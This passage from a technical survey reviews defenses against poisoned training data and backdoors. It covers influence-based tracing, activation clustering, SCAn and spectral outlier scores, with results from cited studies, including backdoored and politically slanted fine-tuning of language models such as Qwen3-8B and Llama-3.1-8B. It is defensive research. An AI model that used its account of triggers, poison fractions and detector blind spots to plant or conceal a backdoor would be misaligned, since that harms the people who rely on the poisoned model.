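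The tests used two sets of 50,000 small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with between 125 and 500 poisoned images. Two of the three attacks changed the label and altered the image, one with a faint pattern across the whole image and the other with a patch in the corner. The third was clean-label. The table compares the method with plain EK-FAC, the approximation it builds on.

| Dataset and attack | EK-FAC recall | EK-FAC precision | Δ-Influence recall | Δ-Influence precision |
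|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, whole-image pattern | 100% | 2.9% | 100% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label | 17.4% | 0.8% | 19.4% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10, corner patch | 67.1% | 2.8% | 99.1% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-100, whole-image pattern | 96.8% | 0.9% | 100% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-100, clean-label | 47.2% | 0.4% | 62.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100, corner patch | 70.0% | 3.2% | 96.9% | 37.3% |

Removing the flagged images and retraining brought the attack success rate below 5% in all six cases with Δ-Influence but in only three with EK-FAC. Li and colleagues conclude that plain influence functions don't reliably identify poison in deep networks. Both methods also flagged many clean images. To catch the 500 images with the whole-image pattern in CIFAR-10, EK-FAC flagged about 17,000, a third of the dataset, and Δ-Influence flagged about 3,800.

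EK-FAC did better on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, 10% of which the researchers poisoned. It removed all three attacks there but still discarded more clean images than Δ-Influence did. For the patch attack, Δ-Influence's precision rose from 49% with one affected image to 67% with five, and hardly improved further with ten. So it seems worth collecting a few examples of a fault before trying to trace it.

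The new label matters more for recall, and the altered image matters more for precision. On the whole-image pattern in CIFAR-10, changing only the label kept recall at 100% but cut precision to 6.3%. Changing only the image raised precision to 28.9%, but recall fell to 26.4%, too low to stop the attack.

Li and colleagues tested whether a defender who has already found a poisoned training image from the clean-label attack can use it as the query. This worked on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 recall was 8.4% and the attack still succeeded every time after retraining. Their explanation is that poisoned examples depend only weakly on one another, whereas the wrong prediction depends on all of them together.

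### Choosing which part of an answer to measure

Unlike an image classifier, which gives one label, a language model can give an answer hundreds of tokens long in which perhaps only one token is wrong. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li and colleagues (a different group) use the term "specification mismatch" for scores that disagree because they measure different things, as the two rankings did in their image-classifier test. They also studied this mismatch with a backdoor in Qwen3-8B, an open language model.

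The model was fine-tuned on 5,000 multiple-choice science questions, each with an explanation followed by an answer letter. In 500 poisoned examples, a trigger appeared in a particular context, and the explanation was right but the letter was wrong. Another 500 contained the trigger in a harmless context, with the right letter. The backdoor had an attack success rate of 81%.

A defender can measure the bad answer in several ways. The usual choice is the query loss, averaged over all the tokens in the response (the response loss). In a response of 50 tokens, the answer letter makes up one fiftieth of this average, and a training example can score highly just by teaching the model to write that sort of explanation. The answer logit is the raw score the model gives the letter before converting scores to probabilities. The answer margin is

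margin = logit of the attacker's letter − highest logit among the other letters.

An example can also have a high influence on the answer logit but none on the margin if it raises the logits of all four letters equally.

The table shows how well TracIn found the poisoned examples with each measure. The top 10% of the ranking contains 500 examples, which is also the number of poisoned examples, so recall and precision are equal there.

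| What the defender measures | AUPRC | Poison recall in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the explanation only | 0.10 | 11% |
| Loss on the whole response | 0.48 | 50% |
| Answer margin | 0.78 | 75% |
| Answer logit | 0.87 | 84% |
| Random ranking | 0.11 | 11% |

The TracIn rows differ only in the quantity whose influence the researchers computed. The whole-response result also varied widely between the three training runs, while the answer-logit result was fairly stable. Li and colleagues deleted the 10% of examples with the highest influence on the answer logit, which left about 80 poisoned examples, and retrained. The attack success rate fell to 5.3%, compared with 5.0% after deleting every poisoned example.

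The answer logit isn't always the best measure. Loss on the explanation worked better in another test, where some training examples had the right letter but an explanation copied from a different question. The estimator matters too. TRAK, LESS (a version of TracIn adapted to fine-tuned language models) and a single-checkpoint gradient product all had an AUPRC of 0.22 or less on the backdoor, whichever measure the researchers used. Switching TracIn from the response loss to the answer logit also helped on two other models, raising the AUPRC from 0.25 to 0.86 on Gemma-2-9B and from 0.12 to 0.46 on Llama-3.1-8B, which had learned a weaker backdoor.

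The harmless examples with the trigger help check whether a score has found the poison or only the trigger. Ranking examples by how similar their embeddings are to the query's had an AUPRC of 0.49, about as good as TracIn with the response loss. But it flagged 21% of these harmless examples, twice as many as a random ranking, while TracIn with the answer logit flagged 0.1%.

### Scores that change between training runs

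Influence scores can also depend on chance. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of two images. One image had a high influence score when it came first and a much lower score when it came second. A defender who deletes the highest-scoring examples from one run might have deleted different examples after another run.

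f-INE scores an example by how clearly its effect stands out from this randomness. At each of many checkpoints, the defender computes the average similarity between the query's gradient and those of a random batch that contains the example. They do the same for a batch without it. This gives two collections of numbers, and the score depends on how easily a threshold can separate them. For a threshold with a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate β,

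μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to a position on the standard bell curve. If the collections are identical, guessing gives α = β = 50% and μ = 0. If a threshold achieves 5% and 20%, μ is about 2.5. The defender uses the value of μ that is largest in magnitude across the thresholds.

To test this on a language model, Panda and colleagues added 50 instructions with subtly negative answers about Joe Biden to a clean instruction dataset, and did the same for abortion. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the result and used ten multiple-choice questions about each topic as queries. Averaged over three training runs, the top 20% of the f-INE ranking contained over 60% of the poisoned instructions about Biden, compared with 44% for LESS and an expected 20% for a random ranking.

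f-INE was also ahead of LESS on abortion, and its scores varied less between runs. Part of the reason may be that LESS averages the similarities over all checkpoints, which hides an effect that is large at only a few of them. One poisoned instruction, a story about Biden's childhood with a slightly cynical tone, was in the top 10% with f-INE but not with LESS. Both methods still leave a reviewer with a long list of mostly clean examples, and the 20 poisoned instructions outside the f-INE list might be enough to keep some of the slant.

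### Searching without a known fault

Before anyone reports a bad output, a defender can look for training examples that make the model worse on trusted data. Li and colleagues tried this in the same study as the Qwen3-8B backdoor, using 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images, 20% of them mislabeled, and 5,000 trusted images. When they used TracIn to rank the training images by how much they were estimated to worsen the loss on the trusted images, 54% of the top 10% were mislabeled, compared with 83% when they used the logit of the correct class instead of the loss. Deleting the top 10% raised test accuracy by 1.1 percentage points with the loss and 3.2 with the logit. But switching to the logit made the ranking worse overall for a method based on the inverse Hessian, so the logit isn't always the better choice.

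In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) used clean validation data to protect models that summarise documents. The attack had no trigger. Its poisoned examples paired ordinary documents with summaries that reversed the sentiment, added toxic language, changed a fact, or portrayed a demographic group unfairly. The researchers used DataInf to estimate each training example's average influence on 1,000 clean documents, and kept the 20% with the largest scores, whether positive or negative.

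They then checked whether the summaries in this shortlist matched their documents. One classifier compared the sentiment of each summary with that of its document, another looked for toxic language, and other checks covered factual consistency and how each summary described demographic groups. They counted an example as poisoned if it failed any check.

With 10% poison, the shortlist contained between 71% and 86% of the poisoned examples, depending on the model and attack. If it contains 80% of them, about 40% of the shortlist is poison. Precision after the checks was between 86% and 96%, so the checks removed most of the clean examples. The checks matched the four kinds of poison in the experiment, and an attack with a different aim could evade them all.

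Thota and Nilizadeh report recall of 84% to 94%, but these figures may overstate how much of all the poison was found. The checks covered only the shortlist, which often held a smaller share of the poison than the reported recall. In one case, the shortlist held 71% of the poison, but the reported recall was 84%. If that means 84% of the poison in the shortlist, overall recall was about 60%.

Clean validation data suited this attack because the poison changed how the models summarised ordinary documents. A backdoor barely affects a model's output on such documents, so their gradients provide little information about it. One alternative is to search for the affected inputs. Hammoudeh and Lowd reasoned that an ordinary prediction depends weakly on many training examples, whereas the prediction for an input that activates an attack depends strongly on an unusually large number of them.

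Their procedure computes the GAS score of every training example for each input the defender wants to check. If v_i is the score of example i, the defender converts it to

anomaly score = (v_i − median) ÷ Q,

where Q measures the typical difference between pairs of scores. The mean and standard deviation would be less suitable, because the poison's own extreme scores would shift them. The defender then takes the κ-th largest anomaly score for each input (the tenth largest, say) and ranks the inputs by it. One clean example with a freakishly high score isn't enough to put an input at the top.

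This method ranked the affected inputs almost perfectly for the speech and image backdoors and the poisoned text. For the clean-label image attack, which affected a single test image each time, the AUPRC was above 0.8, and the researchers say the affected image ranked first about three times in four. To save computing time on the text model, they first scored all the inputs roughly, then used the full set of checkpoints on the most suspicious ones.

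The defender does not need to know which output is wrong to use this search, but the inputs they check must still include an affected one. For a backdoor, that means an input with the trigger. The search also ranks inputs, and one will come top even if nobody has poisoned the data, so a person has to examine the training examples behind the top-ranked input.

### Removing the suspects

After finding a suspicious input, a defender still has to decide how many training examples to delete. Hammoudeh and Lowd delete those with anomaly scores above a cutoff, retrain the model, and test it on the suspicious input. If it still gives the attacker's answer, they recompute the scores and delete more, repeating the process until the answer changes. The table shows the results with GAS when the defender already knew one affected input.

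| Attack | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 98.4% | 0.07% | none |
| Image backdoor | 87.6% | 0.50% | −0.1 points |
| Text poisoning | 99.6% | 0.02% | +0.2 points |
| Clean-label images | 65.1% | 0.02% | none |

The text dataset had 67,349 clean examples and 50 poisoned ones, so the defender lost about 13 clean examples in removing nearly all the poison. The procedure doesn't stop until the chosen input gets a different answer, so the attack success rate on that input was necessarily zero in every case. A better test is whether the trigger still works on other inputs. The attack success rate on all affected inputs fell from 100% to 4.7% for the speech backdoor and from 90.5% to 11.9% for the image backdoor, so one query can be enough to disable most of a backdoor.

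Which poisoned images are removed can matter more than how many. In the clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence flagged only 19.4% of the 500 poisoned images, but deleting everything it flagged ended the attack. When Li and colleagues instead deleted the other 80.6% of the poisoned images, the attack still succeeded every time. They concluded that a few images had done nearly all the damage. The two tests aren't fully comparable, because the flagged set also included about 2,800 clean images (a precision of 3.3%), while the second test deleted no clean images. Stopping the attack that used a whole-image pattern required finding nearly all of its poisoned images.

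Unlearning methods try to avoid the cost of retraining from scratch in every round. Thota and Nilizadeh used gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the flagged examples:

new θ = θ + (step size) × Σ ∇L(flagged example).

Without a limit, this would eventually damage the model's other abilities, so they took at most 50 small steps, tested the summaries on clean documents every ten steps, and went back to an earlier copy if quality had fallen by more than 5%.

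At a 10% poisoning rate, gradient ascent removed the bad behaviour in 85% of cases on average, while deleting the flagged examples and retraining removed it in all cases. Gradient ascent took 14 minutes and retraining took 18. The time saved was larger for the bigger language models, where each round of unlearning took about 8 minutes and retraining took several hours. Computing the influence scores for those models took about three more hours, but the defender only has to do it once.

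Li and colleagues compared five ways of removing the images flagged by Δ-Influence. Retraining from scratch worked well, as did catastrophic forgetting, a quicker method that avoids full retraining. Two others, one based on gradient ascent and one that deletes weights, also ended the attacks but made the models noticeably less accurate. The fifth failed to remove the poison. The difference from the summarisation results is probably due to precision. Raising the loss on flagged examples does little harm when about nine in ten are poisoned, but when most are clean, as in all six CIFAR tests, the model also unlearns things it should know. False alarms do less harm with retraining because the clean examples are only left out of the training data.

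### Where tracing breaks down

Tracing depends on a query that shows the fault. On the Qwen3-8B backdoor, Li and colleagues also tried three other combinations of prompt and answer, with the same model, estimators and poison. The AUPRC never exceeded 0.31, and most results were close to those of a random ranking. Someone who tests a backdoored model only on ordinary prompts would therefore get a ranking whose top examples have little to do with the backdoor.

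Even with a good query, an effect can come from many examples that each contribute little. Li and colleagues' *Δ-Influence* cites an earlier experiment with a patch trigger in which deleting a random half of the poisoned examples failed to end the attack. An accurate estimate of the effect of deleting just one of those examples would be near zero. GAS partly avoids this problem by ignoring gradient size. But Hammoudeh and Lowd expect their search for affected inputs to fail if poison makes up a large share of the data, such as 10%, because its influence then looks normal. The search could also miss an attack with fewer than κ poisoned examples.

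A shortlist of high scores has a similar weakness, because effective poison doesn't always have high individual influence. When Thota and Nilizadeh spread the poison evenly over high, medium and low influence levels, recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%.

These experiments were also small. The largest training set had 67,349 text examples, and the language-model tests all involved fine-tuning. To trace a fault to pretraining, a defender would have to score millions of documents, and at the precisions measured in the CIFAR tests, the list of suspects would be too long for anyone to read. Attackers can also manipulate attribution scores, either to make poison look unimportant or to make a defender delete clean data.

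## Clustering embeddings to find a poisoned group

A defender with no bad output to trace can still look at how a model represents its training data. If some examples in a class have embeddings unlike the rest, the model may be reaching the same label in two ways, one of which may be a backdoor.

### Two routes to the same label

In the traffic-sign attack, the backdoored model labels stop signs with a yellow sticker as speed limit signs. It relies on the sticker to classify these poisoned images, but on the printed number to classify real speed limit signs.

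Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, measured how strongly a trigger alone can determine the label a model gives. They used GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes, and took every poisoned image from a single class. These images made up only 0.5% of the data, yet the model gave the attacker's label to more than half of the images across all classes when the trigger was added. When the researchers added the trigger to random pictures that belonged to no class, the model gave that label to at least 98.7% of them.

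A classifier's last layer scores each class with a weighted sum of the embedding's entries. With 10 classes and an embedding of 512 numbers, the scores depend on only 10 directions in a 512-dimensional space, so two images can get the same label even if their embeddings differ greatly in the other directions.

Clean classes vary too, but Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, suggest why poisoned data should separate more sharply. Training makes a model distinguish stop signs from speed limit signs, but not one kind of speed limit sign from another, and a poisoned stop sign still looks mostly like a stop sign. When the researchers merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, the poisoned images lay close to clean images of their original digits. The 7s, 8s and 9s were much less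 well separated from one another.

### What latent separability assumes

Let r(x) be the embedding of training example x at a chosen layer. Latent separability holds for the class with label t if a rule that uses only these embeddings can divide the examples labeled t into two groups, one with nearly all the poisoned examples and the other with nearly all the clean ones.

The rule must find the poisoned examples without labels showing which they are. If a class has 500 examples and the embeddings have 512 dimensions, someone who knew which examples were poisoned could almost always separate them from the rest with a flat boundary. They could do the same for 50 examples chosen at random, so the existence of such a boundary is little evidence that clustering can find the poisoned group.

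Whether poisoned and clean embeddings separate also depends on the attack, model and layer. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, found that the two separated for a diverse set of earlier attacks, but that this could fail. A separate group may also be clean. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, pasted hats onto correctly labelled cat pictures, and the trained model then tended to classify pictures with an added hat as cats. A tight group of cats in hats could be an attack or an ordinary quirk of the dataset. The researchers argue that nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature without assuming something about the data or the attack.

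### Activation clustering, step by step

The defender first trains a network on the suspect data, poison included. They then run every training example through it, record the activations of the last hidden layer (the embedding), and sort the embeddings by label. The remaining steps treat each label separately.

Distances become less informative in high dimensions, so the defender reduces each embedding to about 10 numbers. Chen and colleagues used independent component analysis, which finds directions along which the values vary independently. It worked better for them than principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. Keeping 6, 10 or 14 numbers made little difference.

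The k-means algorithm then splits the class in two. It starts with two centres, assigns each point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The aim is to minimise the total squared distance from points to their centres.

That aim favours large groups. If a fraction ε of a class of n examples is poisoned and lies at a distance D from the clean average, splitting it off reduces the total by

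n × ε(1 − ε) × D².

Cutting a bell-shaped clean group in half reduces the within-cluster sum of squares by about 0.64 × n × s², where s is the standard deviation in the group's widest direction. At ε = 10%, splitting off the poison reduces the sum more if its distance D from the clean group is greater than about 2.7 standard deviations. The threshold rises to about 8 standard deviations at 1% and about 25 at 0.1%. Independent component analysis rescales the data, which changes these figures, but a small group remains harder to find.

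### Deciding whether the split means anything

K-means produces two clusters whether or not anyone has poisoned the data, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out. The defender therefore needs a way to judge whether the split indicates poisoning, and Chen and colleagues tried three.

Comparing the clusters' relative sizes is the quickest check. Clean classes tended to split fairly evenly, while a class with 15% poison split 15 to 85. The defender must assume a maximum poison fraction and treat any cluster smaller than that as suspect.

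The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data. For one point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and b its average distance to the points in the other cluster. Then

silhouette = (b − a) ÷ max(a, b).

A point's silhouette ranges from −1 to 1, and a value near 1 means that the point is much closer to its own cluster than to any other. For example, if each embedding is a single number and the clusters are {0, 1, 2, 3} and {8, 9}, the point at 8 has a mean distance of a = 1 to the rest of its own cluster and b = (8 + 7 + 6 + 5) ÷ 4 = 6.5 to the other cluster. Its silhouette is (6.5 − 1) ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.85. If the clusters were {0, 1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}, the point at 2 would have a = 1.5 and b = 2, so its silhouette would be 0.25. The score for the whole split is the average silhouette of all the points.

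The last test, exclusionary reclassification, removes a cluster, trains a new model without it, and asks the new model to classify what was removed. The defender computes

ratio = (examples given their own label) ÷ (examples given the most common other label).

The model should classify a stop sign labelled "speed limit" as a stop sign, so a ratio below 1 suggests poison. The most common other label also identifies the class the poison came from.

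The table shows some of the results, comparing each class with an unpoisoned version of itself. Poison made up 30% of the warning signs, about 9% of the negative reviews and 15% of the other classes.

| Class | Smaller cluster, poisoned / clean | Silhouette, poisoned / clean | Reclassification ratio, poisoned / clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 | 15% / 42% | 0.33 / 0.11 | 0 / 8.9 |
| Digit 2 | 15% / 43% | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 8.4 |
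| Digit 4 | 15% / 30% | 0.22 / 0.09 | 0 / 15.5 |
| Speed limit signs | 15% / 37% | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.13 / 3.5 |
| Warning signs | 29% / 45% | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0 / 5.8 |
| Negative film reviews | 9% / 44% | 0.30 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 315.5 |

Reclassification separated all ten poisoned classes in the experiment from their clean versions, but it requires retraining the model. Chen and colleagues suggested a silhouette threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. A threshold of 0.12 would have caught eight of the ten poisoned classes and flagged none of the clean ones. Cluster size is also unreliable in borderline cases, since the smaller cluster held 29% of the poisoned warning signs and 30% of the clean 4s.

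Later evidence on the silhouette score is less encouraging. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) compared sets of clean images with sets that also contained triggered images. The scores overlapped, and many clean sets scored among the highest. The triggers exploited weaknesses in unpoisoned models, so the result is better evidence about false alarms than about recall on planted backdoors.

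The choice of test matters when using the method off the shelf. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox includes an open-source implementation, *art.defences.detector.poison*, and one of its two rules for picking a suspect cluster is to take the smaller one. Applied to the clean classes in the 2018 experiments, that rule would flag between 30% and 47% of their examples. The toolbox also offers reclassification as a second check.

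### The 2018 results

Chen and colleagues first poisoned the MNIST digits by inverting a few pixels in a corner and labelling each altered digit as the next one up. With 10% of every class poisoned, activation clustering correctly classified 99.97% of examples as poisoned or clean, with an F1 score of 99.96%. Results at 15% and 33% were nearly identical. Clustering the raw pixels gave an F1 score of 15.8% at 10% poison and 86.4% at 33%. At 10%, therefore, most of the improvement came from the embeddings.

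They also poisoned LISA, a dataset of American traffic signs, with stop signs that had a sticky note on them. In a dataset of Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, they added positive reviews that ended in a made-up username and were labeled "negative". Detection was perfect on both datasets, at poison rates of 15% and 33% for the signs and 10% for the reviews. A summary of the main words in the smaller review cluster included the username, along with "good" and "fun", which are unusual in negative reviews.

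The researchers repaired the model by giving the poisoned digits their correct labels and continuing training. This took 14 epochs, compared with 80 for retraining from scratch. It cut the error rate on a test set of clean and triggered digits from over 30% in every class to under 2%.

These experiments used small networks and far larger poison fractions than many attacks need. In the traffic-sign experiment, the researchers couldn't plant a backdoor with 10% poison or less, so they couldn't test the detector at those levels. Poisoned and clean embeddings are also harder to separate for some triggers, and *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* gives the example of a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10.

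### One group or two?

Activation clustering is especially weak against source-specific backdoors, in which the trigger works only on images from a certain class. The model must combine the trigger with the rest of the image, so the trigger no longer dominates the embedding. Tang and colleagues found that the poisoned and clean embeddings of the target class overlapped when plotted in two dimensions.

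Their alternative, SCAn (Statistical Contamination Analyzer), uses information from all the classes at once. It describes each embedding as

r = μ_t + e,

where μ_t is the centre of class t and e is variation such as lighting or pose. The main assumption is that e follows the same distribution in every class. The defender estimates its covariance S, a table of how widely the embeddings vary in each direction and how those variations go together, from a small set of trusted data.

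SCAn then asks whether one centre or two better explain a class. It divides the class into two trial groups, computes their centres μ₁ and μ₂, reassigns the examples, and repeats until the groups settle. The test statistic is

J = Σ [ (r − μ_t)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ_t) − (r − μ_j)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ_j) ],

where μ_j is the centre of the trial group that contains r. Each term compares the squared distance to the single centre with the squared distance to the nearer of two.

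The factor S⁻¹ rescales those distances into units of normal variation. A gap of 2 is half a standard deviation in a direction where clean images have a standard deviation of 4, but 10 standard deviations in a direction where they have one of 0.2. Without this rescaling, k-means would treat the two gaps as equal.

Two centres always fit at least as well as one, so J has to be compared across classes. For example, suppose the embeddings are measured along one direction, scaled so that clean images have a standard deviation of 1. A class of 1,000 images, 50 of them poisoned and lying 6 standard deviations away, gives J ≈ 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 6² = 1,710. A clean class of the same size gives about 640. SCAn flags a class if its J is more than about 7.4 robust standard deviations from the median J of all classes.

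Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 backdoored models of each kind on GTSRB and 320 of each kind on CIFAR-10. The table gives each method's false-positive rate, the share of clean classes it wrongly flagged, when it caught 95% of the poisoned classes.

| Backdoor | Activation clustering | SCAn |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, any source class | 0% | 0% |
| GTSRB, source-specific | 77.5% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10, any source class | 0% | 0% |
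| CIFAR-10, source-specific | 21.1% | 0% |

In further tests, SCAn worked with trusted data amounting to 0.3% of the dataset, and it still worked when up to 17% of the supposedly trusted images were poisoned. But with trusted data equal to 1% of the training set, it began to miss poisoned classes when eight or more triggers each targeted a different class, because the comparison relies on most classes being clean. SCAn also needs a reasonable number of classes, because with only two, as in spam filtering, both are equally far from the median and each scores 0.67 whatever the data.

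### Neighbours and density

A defender can also compare each example with its nearest neighbours instead of dividing the examples into two groups. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) applies the nearest-neighbour label test to embeddings. A clean-label poison image can look like a dog and be labelled "dog" but have an embedding among those of frogs. Its k nearest neighbours are then mostly frogs, so the defender discards it.

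With a suitable k, this removed virtually all the poison in two attacks and little clean data. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) reports that recall reached 100% once k was about twice the number of poisoned examples, a number the defender doesn't know. If k is too small, a poisoned example's neighbors can be mostly other poisoned examples with the same label, so the filter keeps it. If the poisoned examples outnumber the clean examples of the class they sit near in the embedding space, a larger k may not help. Stopping the paper's own attack completely required a k above 150 and removed over 70 examples, 45 of them clean.

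Density clustering groups points that lie in crowded regions separated by emptier ones. In DBSCAN, the standard algorithm, a point is a core point if enough others lie within a chosen radius of it. Core points within that radius of each other join the same cluster, along with any other points within that radius of them, and the remaining points are labeled noise. The defender doesn't have to set the number of clusters in advance, so a clean class can form one cluster and a class with two separate backdoors can form three.

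DBSCAN's result depends on the chosen radius. For the points 0, 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9, with only one neighbour required, a radius of 1 gives two clusters, a radius of 5 gives one, and a radius of 0.5 makes every point noise. Chen and colleagues tried DBSCAN but preferred k-means for its speed and accuracy.

A defender can set the radius from the data instead of guessing it. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this when checking a single image submitted to a finished model. It hides more and more of the image, clusters the embeddings of the successive versions, and flags the image if they form more than one cluster, since the embedding should jump when the trigger stops working. The radius is the average distance among the first five versions, times a scaling factor. The defender still has to choose that factor, and a smaller one exposes more backdoors but raises the false-positive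 rate.

### Which model should supply the embeddings?

A model trained on the suspect data may have learned the trigger. Tang and colleagues plotted the embeddings of poisoned images from two source classes. In a backdoored model, the two sets largely merged into one group, separate from the clean images of the target class. In a clean model, the poisoned images were also easy to distinguish from the target class, but because they still resembled their source classes.

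A general encoder, trained earlier on other data, can expose wrong labels. If an image of a dog with a patch in the corner is labelled "aeroplane", its embedding will probably fall among those of other dogs. But if the label is correct and the patch is small, the patch may barely change the embedding, because the encoder was never trained to treat it as important. The poisoned image's embedding will then look like any other dog's.

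Training the inspection model on the suspect data also has drawbacks. The defender has to complete a full training run, and the method works only if the model learns the backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed to implant a backdoor depends on the learning rate, so an inspection model trained at a different rate could fail to learn a backdoor that the deployed model later learns.

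### Captioned images

These methods mostly work one class at a time, but web data often has no classes. CLIP (contrastive language–image pretraining) trains an image encoder and a text encoder on captioned pictures, so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. An attacker can add a trigger to pictures and caption them all "a photo of a banana".

In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP on a poisoned copy of CC3M, a web dataset from which they could obtain 2.3 million image-caption pairs. They then compared each image's embedding with those of 2,048 randomly chosen images and their captions, instead of with those of other images in its class, and used the distance to the 16th nearest embedding as the image's outlier score.

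A low poison fraction helps the defender here. In the full dataset, the poisoned pictures form a tight clump far from everything else. But at a poison fraction of 0.01%, a batch of 2,048 pictures contains on average 0.2 poisoned ones, so a poisoned picture's 16th neighbour is almost certainly clean and far away. At 10%, a batch contains about 205 poisoned pictures, and many of them have other poisoned pictures nearby. The AUROC fell from nearly 100% to 95.4% at this higher fraction, but using the 256th neighbour raised it back to 100%.

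The table gives the AUROC, with the false-positive rate at 95% recall in brackets, for two kinds of image encoder.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 99.8% (0.3%) | 98.5% (6.2%) |
| Faint picture blended over the image | 99.8% (0.03%) | 99.7% (0.07%) |
| Three triggers with different targets | 98.5% (5.9%) | 78.3% (68.9%) |
| Small patch, captions unchanged (clean-label) | 96.8% (12.8%) | 69.2% (84.2%) |

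Poison fractions were between 0.01% and 0.1%. The clean-label backdoor was hard to detect, which may be partly because the vision transformer had learned it poorly, with an attack success rate of 19% compared with 95% for ResNet-50. Poor learning can't be the whole explanation, because another trigger had an attack success rate of only 12% on the vision transformer and was still detected with an AUROC of 98.5%. The researchers suggest screening the data with ResNet-50 and then training any other encoder on what remains.

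Even the best of these figures implies many false alarms. The patch attack on ResNet-50 used about 230 poisoned images. Catching 95% of them at a false-positive rate of 0.3% means flagging roughly 7,000 clean images, for a precision of about 3%. Web data is plentiful enough to make this loss acceptable. Huang and colleagues used a related density score to delete the most suspicious 10% of the data, then retrained from scratch. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 0% for the patch attack and from 95% to 0% for the clean-label attack, though it was still 15% for an attack using three triggers with different targets. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point in most cases. Scoring took about 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, but training the inspection model had taken about 100 GPU-hours.

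They also scored the original CC3M and found 798 copies of similar birthday-cake pictures, all with the same caption. A cake pattern recovered from their trained model worked as a trigger on 92% of test images, although there is no sign that anyone planted it.

### Language-model data

Instruction data has no classes either, so defenders usually cluster the whole dataset. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared two such methods on question-and-answer data for Llama-2-7B, with 10% of the examples poisoned. CUBE clusters a network's hidden states with HDBSCAN, a variant of DBSCAN that works across many radii. GraCeFul clusters compressed gradients, one for each example.

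On WebQA, one of the four datasets, CUBE found all the poison from all four attacks, but its F1 scores of 49% to 53% imply that only about a third of the examples it flagged were poisoned. At that precision, it discards roughly a fifth of the clean examples. GraCeFul found 89% to 90% of the poison with almost no false alarms. Both methods reduced the attack success rate to zero, so the poison GraCeFul missed was too little to keep the backdoor working.

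Every attack in this test added the same misleading text to the answers, which probably made the poisoned examples easier to group. Zhao and colleagues also argue that clustering becomes unreliable when there are few examples, or when the poison is very sparse or in the majority. If most of the data is poisoned, a rule that discards the smaller cluster would remove the clean data. Their method scores each gradient separately instead of clustering.

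Poison without such a shared marker is harder to find. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* tested a group of text detectors that mostly failed, including one that works on embeddings. The paper ran each detector on the instructions alone, the responses alone and the two together. It screened the data before fine-tuning, so no model had yet learned from the poison.

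## Spectral outlier scores

Clustering with k-means often misses small groups of poisoned examples. Spectral methods instead look for a direction in which a class's embeddings are unusually spread out, then score each example by how far along that direction it lies. The approach takes its name from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018).

### One direction, one score

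As in activation clustering, the defender trains a network on the suspect data and sorts the embeddings by label. For each class, they compute the average embedding r̄ and subtract it from every embedding, which centres the class on zero. They then find v, the direction of length 1 along which the centred embeddings vary most. Singular-value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, gives this direction. The outlier score of example x is its squared projection onto v:

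score = ((r(x) − r̄) · v)².

The defender sets ε to the highest poison fraction they consider plausible, removes the highest-scoring 1.5ε fraction of each class, and retrains the network from scratch. They filter every class because they don't know which one the attacker chose, so unpoisoned classes lose examples too.

In two dimensions, each embedding is a dot on a sheet of paper. Suppose 950 clean dots form a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and 50 poisoned dots form an equally round clump 10 units to the right. The average of all the dots lies 0.5 units to the right of the cloud's centre. The vertical variance is still 1, but the clump raises the horizontal variance to

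1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 5.75,

so v is horizontal and runs from the cloud to the clump. A poisoned dot in the middle of the clump is 9.5 units from the average and scores about 90. A clean dot 2 units to the left of the cloud's centre scores 6.25. A clean dot 4 units above the centre is much more unusual, but it scores only 0.25 because the method ignores every direction except v. With ε = 5%, the defender removes 75 dots, probably all 50 poisoned ones and 25 clean ones.

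Tran and colleagues also tried two simpler scores, the length of each embedding and its projection onto a random direction, but these worked less well because the scores of clean and poisoned images overlapped substantially. The spectral method also failed when applied to raw pixels. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, the method is most natural when a backdoor gives the poisoned examples a shared feature direction that clean examples of the same class lack.

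### How far apart the groups must be

Tran and colleagues proved that the method works if the clean and poisoned examples are far enough apart on average. Let μ_c and μ_p be the average clean and poisoned embeddings, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The condition is

‖μ_c − μ_p‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

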